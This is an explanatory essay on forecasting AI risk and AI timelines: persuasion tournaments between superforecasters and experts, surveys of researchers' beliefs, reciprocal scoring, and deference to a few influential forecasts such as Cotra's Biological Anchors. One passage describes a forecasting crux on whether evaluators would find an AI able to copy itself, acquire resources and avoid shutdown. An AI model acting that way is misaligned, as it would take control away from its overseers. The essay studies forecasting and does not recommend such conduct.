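Unlike laboratory subjects asked about the Swiss–Italian border, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) already had views, some of them strong, about whether AI and other dangers could destroy humanity. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, has published conflicting counts of superforecasters and experts. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and another of its posts gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

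Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explained the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It had four stages:

- Participants made their first forecasts alone, without seeing anybody else's.
- Superforecasters then discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts did the same with experts from all the fields involved. Everybody could revise.
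- The organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the participants argued and revised again.
- Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to revise.

Everyone forecast the main risks, including the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. The participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they typically spent dozens of hours.

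The organisers paid for both persuasion and accuracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. For short-range questions, the organisers set money aside to pay accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. This wouldn't work for questions about extinction in 2100, because nobody could collect a bonus for being right. On those questions, participants gave their own opinion without payment. They also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and were rewarded for getting close.

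The organisers had tested this substitute on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions whose answers they could check. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid to predict the truth, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive. The method works only if the group being predicted is accurate, and nobody knows whether forecasts for 2100 are accurate.

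In the first, private stage, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 6%. By the end, the medians had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially moved the other.

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters did shrink, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. But the superforecasters also lowered their estimate, which took them further from the experts' original position. The experts' estimate went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times. Karger gives the narrowing little weight. It is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, and forecasts from people who have spent months discussing a question on the same team are not. News may also have contributed, as more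 people were starting to pay attention to AI safety.

Dropout makes the comparison even less reliable. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cites dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Dropout can change a group's median even if nobody changes their mind. If five experts say 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, their median is 6%. If the two most worried experts then leave, the median falls to 3%. This may not be what happened, and Karger thinks the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much, but he agrees that dropout was a big problem for measuring changes in belief.

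Unlike the laboratory studies and Estimize, the XPT also had no comparison group that kept forecasting without seeing anyone else's answers. So it can show how far people moved, but not how much of that movement came from other participants. The medians also don't show what happened inside each camp. Superforecasters could have moved a long way towards other superforecasters, and experts towards other experts, without changing either group's median.

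### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

One complaint about the XPT was that participants had too many topics to argue about any of them properly. In April and May 2023 the same organisers tried again with AI as the only topic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the resulting report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism.

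For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online, met on video calls and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

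| Group and question | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts, extinction from AI by 2100 | 6% | 3% |
| 2023 sceptics, existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| 2023 concerned group, existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group moved by five points, but not necessarily because of the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of the six said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. There was no control group, so the best available evidence of why people moved is their own explanations, in which they credited outside news at least as much as debate.

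Much of the work went into finding cruxes, which the organisers defined as questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned participants would be somewhat less worried if years passed without such a finding. The sceptics gave the finding only about a 1% chance, but it would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

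Even this question would do little to settle the argument. The organisers calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, it would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. This is mostly because a sceptic who already thinks the finding very unlikely learns almost nothing when it fails to appear. Suppose she gives the finding a 1% chance and would raise her forecast from 0.1% to 1% if it appeared. To be consistent, she should lower her forecast to about 0.09% if it didn't. The organisers add that if a single question could be expected to resolve most of the disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

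Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one side. Progress in alignment research mattered to the concerned participants, as did whether major powers would go to war, which might speed up investment in AI. The sceptics gave weight to real demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully, or of new lethal technologies. Near-term economic effects and many advances in capability were weak cruxes, although they take up much of the public argument.

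For both groups, one strong crux was whether their peers changed their minds about AI risk. The organisers think the more likely reason is that participants would assume their peers had learned something important, though some may simply follow their friends. Deferring to peers' knowledge could be sensible. But if everyone in a circle waits for the others to react to the evidence, the whole circle may react late. If a few of them change their minds for a bad reason, the others may mistake it for a good one.

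The two sides agreed on more than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in wellbeing. They disagreed mainly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

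### Why these forecasters held their ground

The XPT's forecasters barely changed their forecasts in four months of argument, unlike the students in Zurich, who converged after seeing a few numbers. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, says the organisers had expected debate to bring the two sides to similar probabilities.

Participants blamed the tournament's format. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought 59 questions were too many for participants to persuade each other effectively. He wanted to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He made headway with one person who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality, by pointing him to Judea Pearl's work, but expected that the man had other objections they never reached. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies,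 by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, found some excellent and compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood.

These complaints may explain some of the stalemate in the XPT, but they fit the 2023 project much less well. Its participants had one topic, more direct contact and plenty of time, and could summarise their opponents' arguments well, yet they hardly changed their forecasts. They might change them more with a thousand hours instead of eighty, but Karger sees no sign of that.

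Dropout makes the measurements less reliable, but it doesn't explain the stalemate either. Karger suspects that the people who left were the least likely to change their minds. If so, those who stayed should have been easier to persuade than the full group.

Group identity is a more plausible explanation. The XPT had people spend a stage working within their own group before they met the other side, and the 2023 project sorted everyone into two camps. One participant thought that strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness" on both sides. Some loyalties may also have come from outside the tournament, since about 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. But the two groups were already far apart in the private first stage, before there were any teams, so the tournament's teams could not have created the gap,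 though they may have kept it open. Testing this would require randomly assigning some people to mixed teams from the start, which neither project did.

Karger and his co-authors favour an explanation based on feedback. They think the stalemate would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm their views when there was little risk of an embarrassing result. As evidence, they point out that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

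That pattern also has an innocent explanation. People who expect AI to improve exponentially and people who expect slow progress may predict much the same for next year and completely different things for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that short-range accuracy in the XPT was unrelated to beliefs about existential risk, so the early results have not settled who was right about the long run. A lack of feedback can't be enough to stop people from converging, since the Zurich students converged without learning the true answers between attempts.

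The main difference between the tournament and the laboratory is how much participants already knew and believed about the question. A student who has no idea how long a border is should pay a lot of attention to eleven other guesses. Someone who has thought about AI risk for years already knows that many intelligent people disagree with her and has presumably allowed for it, so meeting a dozen more of them tells her little. She may also have decided that they are poor judges of the question. Karger remembers a discussion that stalled after an expert based a forecast on estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

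People who start far apart can stay far apart even when they respond to evidence in the same way. For example, a sceptic might put the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe at 0.1%, and a worried person might put it at 25%. If both consider a piece of evidence three times as likely in a world where AI causes a catastrophe as in one where it doesn't, the sceptic should move to about 0.3% and the worried person to 50%. The gap between them would then grow from about 25 percentage points to about 50, even though they agree about the evidence.

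The forecasts fit this explanation reasonably well. In the XPT, people who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too, as if they thought the world was generally more fragile. The 2023 sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. When the organisers went back to a few XPT forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most did not want to change their forecasts, so it is not surprising that other people's opinions had not changed them either.

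These results don't show that AI forecasters are immune to social influence. Both projects tested whether people would give way to opponents on a question they had already decided, and most didn't. The participants' interest in what their own peers would think by 2030 suggests that an experiment would reveal more if it showed them a shift among people they trust. Benchmark forecasts may also be easier to sway than forecasts of extinction, because few people have a long-held view about next December's top score on a mathematics test, just as few have one about the length of a border.

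### Procedures that keep the useful part of influence

The simplest precaution is to collect a private forecast from everyone before they see anyone else's. This takes almost no effort and lets anyone measure later how far people moved and in which direction. The XPT did this in its first stage, and Estimize has done it since 2015. If the average changes much after people revise their forecasts, readers should see both averages.

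A platform that hides its median until a user has entered a forecast applies the same idea. Users' first forecasts will tend to be less accurate if they can't see the median, so members of a site that ranks them by accuracy may resent the change. Hiding the median benefits the people who use the group's forecast, such as officials deciding what to prepare for.

Delphi panels go further by keeping panelists anonymous and letting the organiser control what feedback they get. Asch's results are one reason to want anonymity. It also prevents one famous panelist from dominating, the problem that spoiled the averages of the centralised groups in Becker, Brackbill and Centola's experiment. But it also means panelists can't tell who knows the most. Asking for reasons as well as numbers makes up for some of this, since panelists can judge an argument without knowing who made it. An organiser who shares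 only the median comes close to repeating the Zurich experiment and may get the same result, a narrower range of forecasts that is no more accurate.

Giving extra weight to people who resist influence is riskier when forecasting AI than it was in Becker, Brackbill and Centola's experiment, where the people who changed their answers least tended to be the best informed. In the XPT, hardly anyone changed their forecasts much, and the superforecasters and the experts can't both be right about extinction. Their resistance might reflect knowledge, loyalty or just a strong prior.

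For debates between committed opponents, Morris and the institute proposed that each side show it understands the other's arguments before rebutting them, and that both agree in advance which near-term events would change their minds. The 2023 project put part of this into practice. It made much clearer what the two sides disagreed about, but did little to reduce the disagreement.

It is still unknown whether any of these procedures improves forecasts of AI capability. None of the experiments above randomly varied whether people forecasting AI capabilities could see each other's answers. The laboratory studies asked about known quantities, Da and Huang studied company earnings, and the XPT and its follow-up let all their participants see what others thought.

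A forecasting platform could copy the Estimize design by hiding the median from a random half of its users on questions about benchmarks and time horizons that resolve within a year. If the blind group's average were more accurate than the other group's 60% of the time, as it was on Estimize, the platform would need about 200 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI questions from the same year are far from independent, so the experiment would have to run for several years. It would also measure only the influence of the displayed median, and most people who forecast AI progress will have read somebody else's prediction before they log in.

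## What experts think other experts believe

Forecasters can only conform to the consensus they perceive. Metaculus shows its users the exact median forecast, but on most questions about AI, researchers have to infer the prevailing view from conference talks, social media and the colleagues who speak up, and they may get it wrong.

Suppose everyone in a field has evidence pointing to AGI in 2040, but each person believes that the others expect it in 2030. If they all give their colleagues' supposed view half the weight, they will all say 2035. Anyone who surveys them will find a consensus on 2035, a date that nobody's evidence supports. When the researchers read the survey, they will become more confident that their colleagues expect AGI sooner than 2040.

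Preference falsification and a few loud voices can both lead experts to misjudge what their colleagues believe. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, describe how such mistakes harm natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language. A young researcher may avoid a topic she thinks is important because she expects reviewers to dismiss it. Others waste pages defending a position that nearly everyone already accepts, or build an argument on a premise they wrongly think is settled. Michael and colleagues cite a suspicion of the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers that the received wisdom in a field may depend less on what most of its members think than on what most of them believe the majority thinks.

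### What language researchers thought about scaling

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with 32 statements, and to estimate what share of the field's active researchers would agree with each. The results cover 327 people who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those who qualified. The table shows some of the figures from the conference version of their paper (2023).

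| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 38% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent work is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
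| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% |

The 30-point gap on scaling was the largest in the survey, while the guesses about AGI were almost exactly right. Both results need some discounting, because people who have no idea tend to guess about 50%. Even if respondents had known nothing about their colleagues' views, their average guess would have been far off on scaling but close on AGI, where opinion happened to be split near the middle.

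But a pull towards the middle cannot explain why respondents ranked two beliefs in the wrong order. They thought faith in scaling was more common than the belief that linguistic structure is necessary, when it was about a third as common. Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of the large models of the time made the enthusiasts seem more numerous than they were. Respondents did know something about each other's views, since their guess about catastrophe was correct even though it was well below half.

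The sample could also explain the gap between the average guess and the survey result. Respondents were guessing about all active researchers, but the 17% comes only from those who answered. Many of them had heard of the survey on Twitter, and 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. But for the average guess to be right, about 49% of the researchers who did not respond would have to agree. American respondents were much more likely than Europeans to think that a model trained only on text could understand language (61% against 31%), so a more representative sample might have shown even less support for scaling.

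Respondents who were more confident in their guesses were not more accurate. Those who called themselves completely confident missed by an average of 20.9 percentage points, the largest error of any group, while those who called themselves slightly confident had the smallest, at 18.5.

The survey took place six months before ChatGPT was released, and Michael and colleagues noted in 2023 that GPT-4 might have changed people's views. The survey is therefore good evidence that a field can misjudge its own opinions, but poor evidence of what NLP researchers think now. A researcher who deferred to what she wrongly thought was the majority view would have expected more from scaling than her colleagues did. Since larger models improved a great deal over the next few years, her forecasts might well have been more accurate as a result.

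### Guesses about digital minds

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts a similar question in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked how likely one was to exist by 2040. Each participant also predicted the median answer of the other experts in their group, and accurate predictions counted towards their pay.

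The 18 AI research and policy experts underestimated their group's median the most, predicting 32% on average when it was 50% (p = 0.01). The 18 digital minds researchers predicted 42% when the actual median was 50.5%, but in such a small group that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Philosophers and other academics predicted 33%, close to their actual median of 35%. The seven professional forecasters overestimated their group's median, predicting 30% when it was 15%, but the group is too small for a useful test.

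The AI experts did not go wrong by guessing "about half", because half was the right answer. All these groups guessed between 30% and 42%, although their real medians ranged from 15% to about 50%. Participants in every group may have had a similar picture of expert opinion, in which case the philosophers were partly lucky.

Caviola and Saad suggest that professional pressure may keep people from voicing short timelines for digital minds, which would make such timelines seem rarer than they are. They also suggest that their sample may be unrepresentative, because they recruited partly through digital minds research groups and AI policy organisations, and people who find the subject important were more likely to take part. A participant could therefore have judged the typical AI policy expert correctly but still been wrong about the experts who took the survey. One participant expected high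 answers from the digital minds researchers because of this selection effect. The survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but only the first would mean that experts in the field misjudge their colleagues' views.

### The 23% chance of rapid progress

A survey report can also give readers a false impression of expert opinion. LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, described three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The organisers reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

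They had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. Critics objected that "best match" covers more than the scenario itself, since a world with even faster progress would also match "rapid" best. Their more serious objection was that a share of panelists is not a probability.

One critic illustrated this with an expert who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects the panel to say "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it is not. The probability that the panel says "rapid" is then

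0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 0.36.

Her answer is 13 points higher than her belief, mostly because the panel has many more chances to be wrong in the likelier case.

An expert's best answer to the question about shares also depends on how it is scored. Suppose she thinks there is a 23% chance of a rapid world, where 90% of panelists would choose "rapid", compared with 20% in any other world. The share will turn out to be either 90% or 20%, but LEAP scored this question by squared error, which makes her best answer 36%, the average of the two shares weighted by their probabilities. Under absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the more likely outcome. An expert with one fixed belief could therefore reasonably write 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on the exact question and the scoring rule.

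The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to infer what the experts believed from their answers. If every expert had answered the literal question optimally, with those assumptions about the panel, an average answer of 23% would imply that they gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If they had expected a tenth of the panel to choose wrongly in either case, it would imply 16%. Few people probably did this calculation. The question, including its descriptions of the scenarios, was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said that he had given his own probability of each scenario. The published average therefore mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

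The organisers asked how the panel would vote because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives a definite result to score forecasts against. They also argued that the panel's judgment deserves more trust than any one member's. Even a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully predict what his peers will say, and the organisers can reward him for accuracy. They added that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

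These are good reasons for asking the question, but they don't make the answer easier to interpret. A panelist who says 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or that the panel will choose more or less at random. The critic proposed asking people separately for their own probability of each scenario and for their prediction of the panel's verdict. The organisers did correct the report and their public summary, which now say the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

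In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance, and 2050 as the median year if they do. In a heading, the Forecasting Research Institute summarised this as most experts expecting AGI before 2100, but the panel's agreement and the arrival of AGI could be years apart. An expert who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it has arrived, should answer 2050.

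### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to reward forecasters for predicting their peers. The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two teams that do not communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The organiser can pay immediately, without waiting for the outcome, even for a question about 2100.

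One worry is that this method rewards people for conforming. Karger and colleagues themselves trace it to a thought experiment by the economist John Maynard Keynes about a newspaper contest. Readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick, so a contestant who wants to win should ignore her own taste.

Karger and colleagues' answer depends on who takes part. In one example, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, the other two can win only by doing it as well. The argument assumes that careful people working separately will reach the same answer,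 but the superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT reached clearly different ones.

Karger and colleagues also present a formal model in which forecasters who care about both the truth and the prize report their honest estimates. In the model, forecasters have only their own private evidence and no shared starting point. But most people who forecast AI have seen a published median, and adding one to the model changes the result.

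A forecaster who sees a consensus of 2040, has private evidence pointing to 2030 and trusts the two equally would honestly forecast 2035. If she is asked to predict the other team's average forecast, she will expect its members' private evidence to centre on 2035, her best estimate of the truth. If they forecast honestly, they will average that evidence with 2040, so she should report 2037.5. But if they reason as she does, their average will be about 2038.8, so she should report that. The reasoning continues until everyone reports 2040 and the forecasts no longer reflect anyone's private evidence.

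Caring about the truth stops this slide partway. If *α* is how much she cares about being right, *π* is how much she cares about the prize, and *w* is the weight her evidence deserves in an honest forecast, then the weight it gets is

*αw* / (*α* + *π*(1 − *w*)).

If *w* is one half and she cares equally about the truth and the prize, her evidence gets a weight of one third and she reports about 2036.7. A larger prize makes her work harder, as the organiser wants, but also moves her report closer to the published consensus.

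The best experimental evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from a trial that the XPT's organisers ran on members of the public. When Karger and colleagues judged only central estimates, people paid to match superforecasters did about as well as people paid to predict the outcome. When they judged the full range of estimates, the people matching superforecasters did slightly worse (p = 0.03). But the superforecasters were themselves competing to predict the outcomes, so they had no reason to guess what others would say. The trial therefore did not test whether forecasters drift towards a consensus when they are rewarded for matching each other.

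A second study did have forecasters predict one another's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives stable answers. That is fair, but both teams were reading the same epidemiological models and news, so they could have agreed without being right. Their combined median forecast for American COVID-19 deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and the actual toll had reached 317,000 by the end of that September. The study had no comparison group, so there is no way to know whether the scoring method contributed to the error.

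Afterwards, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else, on average about 15% away from their true belief. So the incentive to misreport forecasts affects some people, though the effect in this group was modest.

Karger and colleagues admit that a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't has a reason to leave it out. They propose large teams whose members share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team had an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that none of them would find it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The problem could be worse for AI, because this solution only works for information that anyone could find. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model and isn't allowed to discuss it would still have a reason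 to leave out what she knows, which is the information an organiser would most want the forecast to include.

Panel members may also misjudge what their peers believe. If all of them wrongly believe that the others expect AGI soon, each has an incentive to predict an early date. Their predictions will then match, the organiser will pay them, and nobody will discover the mistake. Karger and colleagues would guard against biased panels by choosing people with good forecasting records, but nobody has a record of forecasting AGI.

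The method is better supported where someone can check it. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter article on measuring forecasting skill, scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers identifies skilled forecasters almost as well as scoring them on outcomes. Karger and colleagues recommend treating such scores as an imperfect substitute, and pairing each question about a distant outcome with one about what the other team will predict. An organiser can then compare these predictions with the other team's actual forecasts to see whether forecasters have misjudged their peers.

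## Who defers to whom, and why AI timelines move together

People who state an AI timeline seldom say how they arrived at it. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction had worked out a date for themselves. In Clarke's view, the rest treat one another's dates as independent, although all of them may stem from the same ten or so people, a number Clarke guessed. If the guess is roughly right, people in the effective altruism community will be too sure of their dates, because they hear the same few opinions many times and count each repetition as support.

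One reader replied that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that clever people they trusted were saying so. He spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other clever people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen people were therefore more or less repeating a single forecast. That forecast was correct, as AI reached the threshold about a year later.

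Another reader thought people often defer without noticing. Someone who hears that AGI is ten years away because of some technical trend may believe she is judging the evidence for herself, when she is trusting the speaker, who also chose which trends to mention.

Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported the results of a short survey linked from one of Clarke's posts. The 91 respondents, users of the EA Forum and the related site LessWrong, named the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, in order. The two most common answers were the respondent's own judgment and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any answer below them. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo; the alignment researcher Paul Christiano; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will probably kill everyone; and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked. Each of these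 four was named about twice as often as anyone further down. Respondents gave Metaculus and the large surveys of AI researchers less weight than Clarke had expected.

Clarke also counted Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano as a single cluster, because their views depend on similar assumptions. Some of the less popular people probably defer to the popular ones too. If ten people follow Cotra and ten follow somebody who follows Cotra, she influences twenty forecasts, but only ten would appear under her name in the survey.

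The respondents were self-selected and are unlikely to be typical even of these two forums. They found the survey through a post that warned against careless deference, so they had probably thought about the subject more than most. People in this community also take pride in having their own views, and one commenter suggested that the survey really measured whom people *claim* to defer to. It is also unclear how thoroughly someone must check another person's argument before their impression counts as independent, and respondents may have judged this differently. The survey is decent evidence that Cotra's influence was unusually large among engaged forum users in 2022, but it can't show how much of their timelines came from her.

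### The reach of one report

Cotra's 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*, forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, which she defined by its economic effects. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described it as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her median forecast was about 2050. People often quote this as a date for AGI, which is a different event under most definitions.

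Cotra's median depends on when companies are projected to be able to afford enough computation to train such a system. The amount needed is projected to fall each year as algorithms improve.

In August 2022, two months before the deference survey, Stein-Perlman shared Ajeya Cotra's revised forecast on the EA Forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022). Cotra shortened her timeline mainly because she had lowered her bar for transformative AI (TAI). She now thought AI that could automate most AI research would be enough, since it could quickly produce the other capabilities.

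Cotra also acknowledged social pressure. Most people around her believed in short timelines, and for two years she had constantly heard that hers were too long. She had hardly ever heard that they were too short, although most economists and machine learning researchers would have said so. There was also pressure against a large revision, which would make her earlier work look worse. She didn't know how to correct for either pressure. So people who deferred to Cotra's 2040 forecast may partly have been deferring to her friends, some of whom were also named in Clarke's survey.

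By 2026 even 2040 looked late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the strange-looking assumptions in Cotra's report held up. Computation did drive progress, and she was close on how much companies would spend and how fast prices would fall. Her big mistake was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%, a tripling.

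The assumed rate of algorithmic progress could, by a rough calculation, move a forecast made in 2020 from 2050 to about 2040, with everything else unchanged. Suppose the computation used for training grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, the rate given in the review. If algorithms become 30% more efficient each year, effective computation grows by a factor of 4.7 a year. If their efficiency triples each year, the factor is nearly 11. Growth that takes 30 years at the slower rate takes less than 20 at the faster one.

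Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about image recognition. That paper measured progress on a task that had become easy, and later work found much faster progress on hard tasks. Her report warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and she expected many of them to want a different number. Anyone who adopted her median also adopted this estimate, but the median did not include her warning.

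People disagree about how much harm the report did. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) charged that Open Philanthropy had bad timelines, most notably Cotra's, and that these beliefs controlled funding and crowded out saner ones. He invited insiders to prove him wrong.

One person thought that most of Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety had been aimed at scenarios in which advanced AI arrives sooner, because many of its staff believed those scenarios were easier to influence. Another, who had worked at a laboratory that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a median of about 30 years fairly summarised the organisation's view around 2020, but doubted that this view had much effect on grants for technical research. He remembered a staff member refusing to give him an opinion so that grantees wouldn't adjust their own opinions to match. He accepted that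 some communities had deferred a great deal to Open Philanthropy, more because of its reputation for good thinking than because of its money. He added that people in Yudkowsky's circle deferred just as heavily to Yudkowsky, and that both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

A third commenter's recollection suggests that the private consensus may have favored shorter timelines than the visible one. The commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy said they wanted to take short timelines seriously. They asked the audience to keep this quiet because they feared persuading others to start building AI without persuading them of the danger. This secrecy would have misled an outsider about expert opinion just as conformity would.

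Cotra's report also influenced people who rejected its date. A commenter in the same discussion recalled a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo argued for ten-year timelines and said he was building on Cotra's work. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the method was worthless. He argued that if it gives 2028 or 2050 depending on the inputs, people must be choosing inputs to match their intuitions. That is too harsh, because a shared framework lets people find the input they disagree about, and in this case the decisive one turned out to be measurable. But his objection is partly right, because agreement on a date between two forecasters who use the same model is weak support for the model.

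### Earlier, later, earlier

*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, charts how 15 prominent forecasts changed between 2023 and April 2026. It includes people who had published at least two dated forecasts of roughly the same event, AI automating most purely cognitive work and doing it better, faster and more cheaply than humans. Most of them moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

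The chart looks more precise than it is, because FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four dates and stretched some definitions to make them fit. The 15 forecasts are also not all independent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote *AI 2027* together, Metaculus combines predictions from people who read the other forecasts, and one entry is FutureSearch's own.

Kokotajlo's changes to his forecasts are the best documented. The earlier ones come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), and the later ones from the group's regular updates, beginning with *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is one that the company would rather keep than its whole human research staff.

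| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

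The last change followed a report that METR published on November 5, 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

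### A panel that moved much less

The famous forecasters were unanimous in early 2026, but a larger group was not. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 includes the rise of humans.

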